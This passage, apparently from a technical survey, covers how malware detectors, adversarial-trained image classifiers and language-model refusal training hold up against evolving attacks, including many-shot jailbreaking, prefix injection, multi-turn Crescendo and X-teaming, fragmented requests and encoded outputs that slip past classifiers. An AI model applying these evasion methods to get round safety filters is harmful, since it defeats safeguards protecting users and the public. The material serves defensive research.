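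It is also hard to define which behaviour is malicious. Cohen gave the example of a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software. A compiler that produces a new version of itself counts as a virus under Cohen's definition, though this is a legitimate use of a compiler. Cohen suggested reporting actions that are rare in normal use once they pass some threshold. An attacker who knew the threshold could stay below it, but the virus would then spread more slowly.

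### How learned detectors age

Many newer detectors learn to recognize malware from labelled examples. Researchers often test these detectors by mixing programs from several years and splitting them at random into training and test sets. The detector may then train on later variants of the malware it is tested on, which would be impossible in actual use.

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much this inflates the results. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, trained detectors on the apps from 2014 and tested them on those from the next two years. Their main measure was the F1 score:

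F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged apps that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious apps that the detector flags. A perfect detector scores 1. The table shows how respecting time order affected two well-known detectors and how much monthly retraining helped.

| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split across all years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
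| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–16 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Same, retrained monthly on 1% of new apps | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Same, retrained monthly on all new apps | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Without retraining, DREBIN missed 3,851 malicious apps and wrongly flagged 965 harmless ones, so its main problem was failing to recognize newer malware. Retraining on 1% of new apps achieved about half the improvement of full retraining. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 programs a day. At that rate, labelling the 709 apps in that 1% would take about nine days, and labelling all 71,988 would take 900 days, longer than the two years the test covered.

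The researchers picked the 1% of apps about which the detector was least certain. This makes good use of analysts' time but can overlook malware that the detector confidently classifies as harmless. A developer who looks for new jailbreaks only among prompts that a classifier flags as suspicious can likewise miss those it confidently classifies as harmless.

The share of malware in the test also affects the score. MaMaDroid scored 0.96 in correct time order when 90% of the apps in both training and testing were malicious, but a detector that flagged every app would have scored 0.95 on that test. Jailbreak tests with few harmless prompts can likewise make an overcautious filter look good.

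More recent tests show similar losses. Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, used 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with none from 2015. They trained detectors on the 2013 apps and tested them on later ones. These are the F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for one common learning method:

| Information used | 2014 | 2016–17 | 2018–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of the app's files | 91.6 | 40.3 | 35.7 |
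| Behaviour when the app runs | 85.2 | 34.7 | 25.3 |

The scores varied a lot from year to year, but the behavioural detector clearly did not age better. One likely reason is that its data included web domains, file paths and commands, which malware writers can change and still carry out the attack. Harmless apps also changed, and by most measures they changed more than malicious ones, so some of the decline would have happened even if no attacker had tried to evade detection.

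The choice of features also matters for Windows programs. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 detectors on programs from 2017 or earlier and tested them on programs from 2019 to 2022. The best detector used features designed by experts, and MalConv learns directly from a file's bytes. Both started with an F1 score of 0.99, so a test at release would have shown almost no difference between them, but the best detector's score fell to 0.78 and MalConv's fell to 0.52.

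A detector that reasons about a program's purpose might stay accurate for longer. *MARD* (2026) reports that a system based on language models kept its F1 score above 0.84 for five years, while detectors with fixed features declined sharply from 2019. However, the language models' training data may have included later text about malware from the test years, which would be the kind of future information that Pendlebury and colleagues tried to exclude.

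Keeping up with new malware and resisting evasion are largely separate problems. In *REPLICANT* (2026), detectors that were continually trained on newly labelled programs performed much better as programs changed over time. But attacks designed to evade them still succeeded 98.2% of the time when the attacker had full access to the detector, and 88.5% with more limited access. Training on evasive examples cut the attacks' success rate to nearly zero but did little to slow the detectors' decline over time. A method that combined both kinds of training did well on both tests, though the attackers did not change their strategies. A language model trained on each month's jailbreaks may therefore keep up with common prompts but still be vulnerable to an adaptive attack.

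### What signatures do well

Signatures are still valuable because attackers reuse so much malware. Kamol and colleagues estimate that services such as VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus products, process about 1.8 million samples a day. Human analysts could inspect only a tiny fraction of these, but a computer can compare a file's hash with a list of known malware hashes almost instantly. Anyone who wants to spread a known virus therefore has to alter it first, and many would-be attackers lack the skill to do that well.

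One analyst's work can also protect every customer. Cisco maintains ClamAV's signatures and distributes them in a file that users' computers download. Ször and Ferrie estimated that writing a new polymorphic virus took weeks or months, while a researcher might need only minutes or days to detect it. Defenders lost this advantage when a virus required changes to the scanner itself, because those changes could take weeks or months to reach every platform.

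MITRE's *File Content Rules*, a guide to this kind of defense, notes that large signature collections can slow scanning and that some vendors have to delete old signatures. Old malware could then work again, much as spammers' abandoned words became useful again once filters no longer treated them as signs of spam.

A patch to a language model on the developer's servers can take effect even faster, since it applies to every user's next request. It should be particularly good at stopping people who copy a jailbreak from the internet and could not write one themselves. It does not change copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

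### What a jailbreak cannot change

A jailbreak can take almost any form the model understands, so its wording is no more stable than the bytes of a polymorphic virus. Defenders would do better to look for something the attacker can't change without giving up the goal than for particular wording. The obvious candidates are the harmful request and the harmful output.

The model has to work out what the attacker wants before it can help, so a filter that understands everything the model does could, in principle, recover the same request from an encoding or a fictional story. A patch that taught the model to respond to the request's meaning would then stop disguises that were not in its training data. But an attacker can also split a project into individually harmless questions and ask them in separate conversations or on separate accounts. No single prompt then contains the harmful request,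 and a filter would have to connect the prompts to find it.

The output seems more stable because the attacker needs useful information. A classifier that reads outputs works somewhat like an emulator, since it inspects the result after the model has processed the disguised prompt. However, a virus must eventually become instructions that the victim's computer can execute, and a scanner on that computer has a chance to observe them. A model's answer goes to a person, who can decode it elsewhere, so if the answer is encoded, the plain version may never appear on the developer's servers. Evading classifiers this way lowers the quality of the answers. Claude Opus 4, for example, gave far fewer correct science answers under attacks that evade classifiers.

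Even a plain answer can be hard to judge, because whether it causes harm depends on what someone does with it later, which the developer usually cannot see. Instructions for finding a software flaw can help someone repair it or exploit it, just as copying code is normal for a compiler and harmful in a virus. Output filters should therefore work best for narrow subjects where few people have a legitimate need for the details, and worst for general skills such as programming.

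Prompt injection is closer to malware in this respect. The attacker may want the model to send a payment or forward private files, and the attack fails unless the model does so. A developer can require the user's approval for payments, however the attacker worded the planted text. When the attacker wants only information, there may be no such action to block.

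## Image classifiers trained on the attacks used against them

Training on evasive examples made some malware detectors much harder to evade. Much of what researchers know about this kind of training comes from image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows. A digital image is a grid of numbers, so researchers can state exactly how far an attacker may change it and measure how well a defense works within that limit.

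### Small changes that alter the answer

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. In images, the alteration is often too faint to see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy shifted the color values of a photograph by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, and the classifier GoogLeNet labeled the photograph differently.

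They explained this with a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features as a naive Bayes spam filter does. If an image has n pixels with an average weight of size m, and the attacker shifts every pixel by ε in the harmful direction, the score moves by

ε · m · n

Suppose ε is 0.01 and m is 0.1. Then the score moves by 0.1 with 100 pixels and by 100 with 100,000 pixels. Each change is too small to notice, but all the changes push the score the same way. Neural networks are not linear overall, but their designers make them behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train.

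To find the harmful direction for each pixel, an attacker can use the gradient. This gives the effect of a tiny change in each pixel on the loss L, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. Goodfellow and colleagues' attack takes a single step, moving every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of the digits altered by the attack with ε set to 0.25. Training the network on altered digits with the correct labels, and making new ones as the network changed, cut its error rate on the attack to 17.9% and slightly raised its accuracy on ordinary digits. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, because random changes mostly cancel out.

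### A model that learned to weaken the attack

This looks like a successful patch, but the test used the same attack as the training. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, examined a larger classifier that had learned from a similar one-step attack on ImageNet, a big collection of photographs. They compared its error rates with those of an ordinary classifier of the same design:

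| Attack | Ordinary classifier | Classifier trained on the one-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| The one-step attack used in training | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| The same attack after a small random step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| The worst of 20 attacks transferred from other models | 51.2% | 40.8% |

The training appeared to remove nearly all the harm from the one-step attack. But an attacker could still make the classifier fail on most images by first changing the pixels slightly at random, while staying within the same overall limit.

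The cause was gradient masking, where a model's gradients no longer lead an attacker to adversarial examples that still exist nearby. Training had rewarded the classifier for a low loss on whatever images the one-step attack produced. The classifier could achieve this by resisting every small change, or by making the loss curve sharply around each training image so that the gradient there points in a useless direction. An attacker can get around this curvature by taking a small random step away from the image before following the gradient.

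Tramèr and colleagues confirmed that the attack itself had become weaker. Adversarial examples made with the patched classifier's gradients fooled a different, undefended classifier 31.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for examples made with the ordinary classifier's gradients.

To fix this, they also trained the classifier on adversarial examples made on other, fixed models, which it could not weaken as it trained. This lowered its worst error rate on transferred attacks from 40.8% to about 34%, while its error rate on ordinary images rose to between 23.6% and 24.2%. The added examples did not help against stronger attacks that used the classifier's own gradients.

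They also describe a 2017 competition in which the winning defense classified 95.3% of attacked images correctly on average, but only 11.8% under some of the attacks. Average results can mislead because an attacker who can try several methods will choose one of those attacks.

### Searching for the worst change

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from the protection they wanted and derived the training from it:

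min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label and θ the model's weights. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, δ is one of those changes, and E is the average over all images.

The inner maximization searches S for the change to an image that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimization then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed image. For the next batch of images, the search starts again against the updated model.

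One test used CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten categories. The attack could change each color value, on a scale from 0 to 255, by up to 8. It started at a random point within this limit and took seven steps along the gradient, returning to the permitted range whenever a step left it.

If the loss is low even for the worst change in S, no permitted change can fool the model on that image, whichever attack someone uses. But the search may miss the worst change. To check this, Mądry and colleagues repeated the search from 100,000 random starting points on several images. The final losses were very similar, which is good evidence, though not proof, that other attacks using the gradient would rarely find anything much worse.

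Their MNIST model classified 98.8% of ordinary digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. Their CIFAR-10 model classified 87.3% of ordinary images correctly and 45.8% under attack. The same network reached 95.2% on ordinary images after normal training, so training against attacks lowered that accuracy by about eight percentage points. It also required a large network, as small ones trained this way sometimes learned to give the same answer for every image.

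This method differs from training on a stored list of attacks because it searches for attacks on the current model. A stored list contains changes that fooled an earlier version of the model. Once the model has learned from them, its weights are different, and other changes may now do the most damage. In the spam example, retraining on messages padded with "meeting" and "Thursday" did not protect the filter against other innocent words. Mądry and colleagues' method would search in each round for the words that currently lower a message's spam score most, and train the filter on those.

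Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) provide a rough comparison in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. One defense they examined trained partly on adversarial examples made against an earlier model. When each color value could change by up to about 4 out of 255, this defense classified about 16% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while Mądry and colleagues' training achieved over 70%. The examples from the earlier model may not explain the whole difference, because this defense also trained on one-step attacks instead of a full search.

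A patch that targets a specific jailbreak pattern is usually closer to the stored list, because its examples are prompts that worked on an earlier version of the language model.

### Changes outside the permitted set

The search protects only against the changes that S includes. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model lost accuracy sharply when they allowed slightly larger pixel changes than in training.

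Tramèr and colleagues rotated the digits by 20 degrees, which alone caused less than 5% error, and then applied a multi-step attack within the original limit. The model's accuracy fell to 65%. When they also flipped five random pixels in each image, accuracy fell below 50%, although a person could still read the digits.

They found another reason to be cautious about MNIST. Nearly all its pixels are close to pure black or pure white, so rounding them removes most small changes. An ordinary network with this rounding step and no adversarial training was about as robust as Mądry and colleagues' model, but there is no such simple fix for photographs.

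A developer could add rotations and flipped pixels to S, but *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) showed that protection against one kind of change can conflict with protection against another.

Suppose each input has one strong feature, either +1 or −1, whose sign matches the correct answer 95% of the time. It also has 10,000 weak features, each of which averages 0.02 in the correct direction, with random variation of about 1. The sum of the weak features averages 200 in the correct direction and typically varies by 100, so its sign matches the correct answer about 98% of the time. A classifier could rely on either the strong feature or this sum.

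| Attacker's permitted change | Effect on the strong feature | Effect on the sum of weak features |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature by up to 0.04 | Too small to change its sign | Moves from 200 to −200 |
| Changes that add up to at most 2 | Can move from +1 to −1 | Moves by at most 2 |

A classifier that relies on the strong feature resists many tiny changes but fails against one large change, while a classifier that relies on the sum does the opposite. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier for this task can average below 50% error across the two attacks, the same error rate as always giving the same answer.

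The conflict was less extreme on real images, but still visible. Models trained against several kinds of change usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than those trained against only one. On MNIST, a model trained against three kinds of pixel change reached only about 50% accuracy under attack, partly because of gradient masking. Combining a small rotation with pixel changes could also be more effective than either alone, much as combined jailbreaks worked better than single ones against Claude v1.3.

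### What happened to published defenses

By 2018 many researchers had proposed other defenses, often reporting better results than Mądry and colleagues had. Athalye and colleagues examined nine from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. They included every defense whose developers claimed it could withstand an attacker with full access to the model, except two with mathematical proofs of security. One of the nine was a detection method that its developers had not intended as a defense.

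Seven of the nine defenses relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that results from a defense's design. Some processed the image in steps that had no useful gradient, and others added randomness so the gradient changed each time. New attacks that worked around these obstacles defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. One of the six resized and padded each image at random. Its developers' strongest attack had left it with 32.8% accuracy, and they had dismissed a stronger one as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and reduced the accuracy to zero.

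The two other defenses, Mądry and colleagues' training (47% on CIFAR-10) and the method that used stored examples, kept the robustness their developers had claimed, though the developers of the second had claimed little.

Athalye and colleagues also argue that a defense is no more robust because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. This is true when the attacker has a private copy of the model, but less so when the delay gives a provider time to ban the attacker.

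They urged researchers to test new defenses with adaptive attacks, and within two years nearly all papers on new defenses did. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, checked whether these tests were good enough. They picked 13 defenses from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, each to illustrate a different idea. They reduced the performance of all 13 well below the published figures. These are five of the results on CIFAR-10:

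| Defense | Original test | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Network parts designed to hide gradients, with adversarial training | 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% |
| Detection of attacks by their response to added noise | 71.4% detected | 0% |
| Random removal and reconstruction of pixels, with adversarial training | 50% accuracy | 32% |
| Blending each image with others, with adversarial training | about 57% accuracy | 43.9% |
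| A set of adversarially trained detectors | 55% accuracy | 37% |

In the four rows that involve adversarial training, the complete defense did about as well as or worse than adversarial training alone. In some cases the added parts made the attack used in training less effective, so the model learned from weak examples.

The original tests often failed because researchers reused an adaptive attack that had defeated an earlier defense, without redesigning it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defenses before they knew the results and reported all of them, so they did not select for failure. But they chose the defenses for variety, so the result does not show that every defense published in those years would fail. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper, reports a similar outcome for defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

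Language models can now automate some adaptive attacks, although Tramèr and colleagues believed that nobody could, because each defense needed its own attack. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) had language models attack published image defenses without human help, and their two systems broke 13% and 21% of them. Language models have become much better at programming since then, so the share is probably higher now.

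### The best defenses now

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests image classifiers with a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the leaderboard's most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of ordinary images correctly and 75.28% under attack, with the same limit of 8 out of 255 that Mądry and colleagues used. The best undefended model reaches 99.5% on ordinary images.

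That is a large improvement on the 45.8% of 2017, but attacks still add about 18 percentage points of error, even within a limit that the developers knew in advance. The true figure may be worse, because the leaderboard's attacks are not designed for each model. For example, the top model includes *MeanSparse* (2024), a modification applied after training, and an attack designed for it might succeed more often.

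Robust models' loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs is clearer on ImageNet, where the images are harder to classify. Bunzel reports that the ten most robust ImageNet models average 77.9% accuracy on these photographs, compared with 91% for the best undefended model. Part of the gap comes from differences in the models' designs. When Bunzel compared all 30 robust ImageNet models with undefended models of the same or the closest available design, the average gap was 8.5 percentage points.

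*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that adversarial training still withstands adaptive tests, but that it becomes harder to use as models grow and the robustness it provides does not carry over to other kinds of change.

### What carries over to text

To train a language model this way, a developer would first need a set S of permitted changes, and nobody has agreed on one for text. In the image experiments, the attacker had to leave the picture looking almost the same, but a jailbreak can be any text the model can interpret.

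The loss is also harder to define for language models. An image has a correct label, but whether a jailbreak has succeeded can depend on who or what judges the answer. *Position* (2025), a paper on research into attacks on language models, argues that the problems in this field are less clearly defined than those with image classifiers, and harder to solve and evaluate.

Even with an agreed set and loss, the search would be difficult. A pixel's value can be changed slightly in the direction of the gradient, but a word can only be replaced with another word. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that automatic attacks on language models are weaker than jailbreaks written by people. Training against automatic attacks could therefore repeat the mistake of training on the one-step attack. Some researchers instead search for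 harmful changes to a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, because these can vary smoothly.

A developer can still do better than training on a stored list of jailbreaks. Another language model can write new variants of a jailbreak against the current version of the developer's model, and the developer can train on the ones that work, then repeat the process. This is closer to Mądry and colleagues' method, but it covers only the kinds of variants that the attacking model produces. If that model only rewords requests, the patched model may never be trained on an encoded one.

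The developer also needs to check that the patch has not just made the automatic search less effective. Athalye and colleagues consider it a warning sign when attacks made without access to a model work better than attacks that use its gradients. A comparable check for a language model is to try jailbreaks written by people or developed on other models. If these succeed more often than the search used in training, the search's low success rate is probably due to a weak search.

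## Fine-tuning against many-shot jailbreaking

Image classifiers trained against small changes did worse when attackers made slightly larger ones. Researchers can run a similar test on language models with many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that grows stronger as the prompt gets longer. They can train a model on short versions of the attack and then measure how well it resists long ones.

### How the attack works

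The attacker fills a long prompt with an invented conversation in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, then asks the real question at the end. A few of these examples, or "shots", usually make no difference, but with enough of them the model continues the pattern and answers.

The attack exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without changing its weights. For instance, a model shown several English words with their French translations will translate the next word. The attack became practical when developers enlarged the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. According to Anthropic's research post *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), windows held about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) at the start of 2023, and some held a million or more by April 2024.

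The research paper behind the post is by Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. They tested Claude 2.0 on four kinds of harmful request and recorded how often it gave a harmful answer:

| Examples in the prompt | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 32 | 4% | 18% | 8% | 12% |
| 128 | 29% | 51% | 64% | 40% |
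| 205 | 39% | 73% | 68% | 57% |

The attacker doesn't need examples on the same subject as the final question. When that question was about deception, examples of discrimination alone failed, but a mix of every category except deception worked. On a public set of harmful requests, an attack with 128 examples succeeded 31% of the time against Claude 2.0, compared with 2% for the best earlier attack.

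Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, recorded the activations of two small open models for a harmful question as they put more examples in front of it. With one example, the activations resembled those for other harmful requests, but they shifted progressively as examples were added, and with 16 they resembled those for harmless requests.

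### A law for longer prompts

An attack success rate reveals little while an attack still fails every time. Anil and colleagues therefore measured the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer, a number that falls towards zero as the model becomes more likely to give that answer. On every task they tried, it followed a power law:

−log P(harmful answer) ≈ C · n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples, and C sets how unlikely the harmful answer is when there are few of them. The exponent α determines how quickly extra examples help the attacker. K is a floor that the value approaches as n grows. If K is zero, the law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so researchers call C the intercept and α the slope.

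Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve when a model learned harmless tasks, such as answering trivia and logic questions, from examples. This suggests that the attack and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism. If they do, a patch that stops the attack could also make the model worse at learning from a user's examples. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to have larger exponents, so the attack needed fewer examples to work on them.

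### What training changed

Anil and colleagues measured the curve at several points during ordinary alignment training (supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make a model helpful and harmless). C rose, so short attacks became less likely to work, but α did not fall.

They then trained on the attack itself. The fine-tuning prompts had 1 to 10 examples, some harmful and some harmless, always followed by a harmless final answer. The test prompts had up to 30. Another experiment used reinforcement learning, with many-shot prompts in place of the usual harmful requests. Both kinds of training raised C and left α almost unchanged.

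The fine-tuned model had learned to give harmless answers by default, since examples of harmless answers no longer made such answers more likely. Harmful examples still made harmful answers more likely, at about the same rate as before fine-tuning. Anthropic concludes in its post that this kind of fine-tuning "merely delayed the jailbreak".

### What a higher intercept is worth

Suppose K is zero and the attack usually works once the negative log-likelihood falls to a danger threshold T. Setting C · n^(−α) equal to T gives the number of examples the attacker needs:

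n = (C / T)^(1/α)

The values of C and α below are invented. The prompt lengths are based on 340 tokens per example, roughly the average in Anil and colleagues' 205-example prompts.

| Model | C / T | α | Examples needed | Prompt length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any patch | 8 | 0.5 | 64 | 22,000 |
| After a patch that doubles C | 16 | 0.5 | 256 | 87,000 |
| After a patch that halves α | 8 | 0.25 | 4,096 | 1.4 million |

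Doubling C makes the attacker's prompt four times as long, which still fits easily into a million-token context window, but halving α makes the prompt too long to fit.

An attacker may also be able to undo a rise in C. When Anil and colleagues combined many-shot prompts with prefix injection, which tells the model to begin with an agreeable phrase, they got more harmful answers at every prompt length. If a combination like this halved C, the attacker in the second row would again need only 64 examples.

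Raising C helps more when α is small. With an α of 0.1, doubling C would multiply the number of examples an attack needs by 1,024. Anil and colleagues accept that raising C might be enough for a model with a limited context window. If a defense raised K above the threshold, no prompt would be long enough to work, but their training didn't noticeably change K.

The power law may also not hold for prompts much longer than anyone has tested. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) derived a different curve by treating the model as if it used the examples to infer what kind of text it is continuing. Each example multiplies the odds that the text contains harmful answers. If each one doubles the odds, starting odds of 1 to 1,024 become even after 10 examples. If safety training cuts the starting odds to about 1 to a million, they become even after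 20. Under this curve, training adds a fixed number of examples to the attack, which is a smaller obstacle for an attacker who already needs hundreds.

On real language models, the two curves fitted about equally well. Arora and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, before and after its instruction training. The training had lowered the starting odds of harmful behaviour, but with enough examples the behaviour came back. This agrees with Anil and colleagues' result, which came from different models and a different formula.

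### Changing the prompt instead of the model

Anil and colleagues also tried two defenses that add text to the prompt. One put 20 examples of refusals at the start. Against prompts with 205 harmful examples, it cut the attack success rate only from 61% to 54%. The other placed a warning about possible tricks before the user's text and a short reminder after it, which cut the rate to 2%.

That is a much larger drop than fine-tuning produced, but the test used only static attacks, which were ordinary many-shot prompts with 8 to 205 examples. Anil and colleagues report no attempt to design an attack around the warnings, and they left the effect on harmless requests for later work. Anthropic's post mentions the risk that variations might evade detection.

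The position of the added text probably explains part of the difference. Chen and colleagues' defense adds one example of a refusal. Against Llama 3.1 8B, many-shot attacks succeeded 58.0% of the time when the example was at the start of the prompt, 42.5% when it was in the middle, and 4.2% when it was at the end, after the attacker's question. With the example at the end, false positives barely rose. But the example is the same for every prompt, so an attacker could learn it and write a prompt that accounts for it. Chen and colleagues tested four existing kinds of attack, but none designed for their defense.

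### A study that flattened the curve

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a different result when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples. These included ordinary conversations, number puzzles that the model had to solve from examples in the prompt, and many-shot attacks followed by proper answers.

Half of the attacks used invented labels in place of the special markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. A company that hosts a model can strip the real markers from a user's text, which would force an attacker to use substitutes like these.

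They tested the model on new attacks from the two collections used in training and on attacks from two others. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged the answers to attacks with the real markers, and the table gives the share it found inappropriate. The table also gives the slope of the curve for attacks with invented labels. A negative slope means that extra examples help the attacker, and a slope of zero means that they make no difference.

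| Examples in the attack | Inappropriate answers before | Inappropriate answers after | Slope before | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, collection used in training | 44% | 2% | −0.022 | −0.013 |
| Harmful requests, second collection | 29% | 1% | −0.003 | 0.003 |
| Harmful requests, third collection | 21% | 4% | −0.007 | 0.001 |
| Insults, collection used in training | 96% | 0% | −0.013 | 0.005 |

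The attacks contained 48 examples, except for the third collection, where they contained 28. Fine-tuning removed the downward slope in three of the four rows and reduced it in the fourth. It also helped on collections of harmful requests that were not in the training data.

The side effects were small. On a test of harmless requests that look dangerous, the fine-tuned model refused fewer than the original did. It was also as good as the original at learning a new task from examples, which is evidence against the worry that any effective patch would damage in-context learning. But in long, ordinary conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the original model's answers better 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's better 22% of the time.

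### Whether the two results conflict

The studies reached opposite conclusions about the slope, but they differed in several ways that could explain this.

The most important difference between the two studies is the length of the attacks. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 examples and tested on up to 30, so they measured whether the patch worked against attacks longer than those in training. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 examples of harmful requests and up to 65 insults, and never tested more than 48. Their result shows that fine-tuning can flatten the curve within the range of lengths used in training. It is weaker evidence about longer attacks, which matter most for a model with a large context window.

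Ackerman and Panickssery's results suggest that longer attacks could still work. In the first row of their table, the slope remained negative, and they estimated that the fine-tuned model would start to give harmful answers at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. That was four times the context window they gave for their model, but many newer models can read far more. They suggest that training on longer attacks might solve this problem if it arose.

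They attribute the disagreement mainly to their training data. They report that the fine-tuned model did not generalize beyond its training set when that set left out the attacks with invented labels. This is plausible, because a model that sees the same labels in every attack could learn to recognize the labels instead of the pattern of harmful answers. Anil and colleagues had found that changing the labels shifted C but not α and made the attack somewhat more effective.

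The size of the model may also matter. Replacing the real markers cut inappropriate answers to harmful requests to 1% or less in the untrained Llama model, and Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that the model was too weak to make sense of unfamiliar labels. Anil and colleagues found that among Claude 2.0 models, larger ones learn faster from examples. In Arora and colleagues' experiments with very small models and artificial data, larger models also needed more fine-tuning to suppress an unwanted behaviour. A method that flattens the curve in a model with eight billion parameters might therefore be less effective in a much larger one.

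The difference in measurement is less likely to be the cause. Anil and colleagues summed the negative log-likelihood over all tokens in the harmful answer, while Ackerman and Panickssery averaged it per token. If all answers had the same length, the total would be the average multiplied by a constant, which changes C but not α. Answers of different lengths could change α a little, because a total gives long answers more weight.

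The two results are therefore compatible. Fine-tuning on short attacks gave little protection against adding more examples, while fine-tuning on a wider range of lengths and formats gave much more protection within that range. A direct test would be to fine-tune a large model on Ackerman and Panickssery's mixture, with up to 50 examples per prompt, and then attack it with prompts containing several hundred.

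### Many-shot attacks on newer models

Many-shot prompts have become a common test, and are one of six attack strategies in a benchmark for quick defenses against new jailbreaks. They work less well on newer commercial models than they did on Claude 2.0. Chen and colleagues compared them with two attacks that spread a request over several turns of conversation. One, Crescendo, escalates gradually, and in the other, X-teaming, language models adapt the conversation to the target's replies. These are the attack success rates on one set of harmful requests, without any added defense:

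| Model | Many-shot | Crescendo | X-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 77.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% | 48.8% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 46.0% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 57.0% | 36.4% |

The many-shot prompts for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 32 examples. The paper gives inconsistent numbers for the Llama and Qwen results. In a separate test with 256 examples, the attack succeeded 10.7% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% against DeepSeek-V3, so longer prompts did not make it very effective. None of these models was its developer's newest when the study appeared in May 2026, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

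An attacker targeting GPT-4o would have had little reason to use a many-shot prompt, because X-teaming worked almost nine times as often. A patch that reduced the many-shot success rate from 10.2% to zero would mainly have led attackers to use other methods.

Chen and colleagues also tested two existing defenses that fine-tune a model to resist harmful multi-turn conversations. On Llama 3.1 8B, these cut the success rate of many-shot attacks from 63.5% to 28.0% and 25.0%, so training against multi-turn conversations also partly protected the model against many-shot prompts. The more effective defense raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 9% to 28% on one test.

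Commercial developers rarely publish enough about their training to show why many-shot attacks became less effective. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, provide one clue. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested o1-preview and o1-mini, which OpenAI had not trained to resist many-shot attacks. The attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time on a set of harmful requests. Putting the requests in the past tense raised the rate to as much as 25%, although some of those requests were ambiguous enough that an answer might not break any rule.

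They also used many-shot prompts to make the models give wrong answers to arithmetic problems, where success is easy to judge. Longer prompts helped the attacker, but at any given length the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. This protection did not require examples of the attack, but the model had to actually do the reasoning. A many-shot prompt designed to make the model think less was noticeably more effective against o1-mini than against o1-preview.

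Long inputs cause other problems that a patch against many-shot prompts might not fix. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), models that first refused harmful requests became much more likely to comply as the user persisted over more turns. In the shorter conversations, the share of safe answers fell from nearly 100% to about 45% by the eleventh turn. The model's earlier compliance may act somewhat like the invented examples in a many-shot prompt, though the experiment could not separate its effect from other causes.

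*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on harmful requests broken into incomplete fragments and scattered through a long text. The models were less likely to refuse these than the same requests stated openly, particularly in longer texts, and more reasoning had only limited benefit. Such a prompt contains no long run of harmful questions and answers, so a filter that looks for one would miss it.

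## Requests in the past tense and training for consistent refusals

Many-shot attacks need long prompts, but a much smaller change was often enough to get past refusal training. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) reworded harmful requests that models refused as questions about how people had done the same things in the past.

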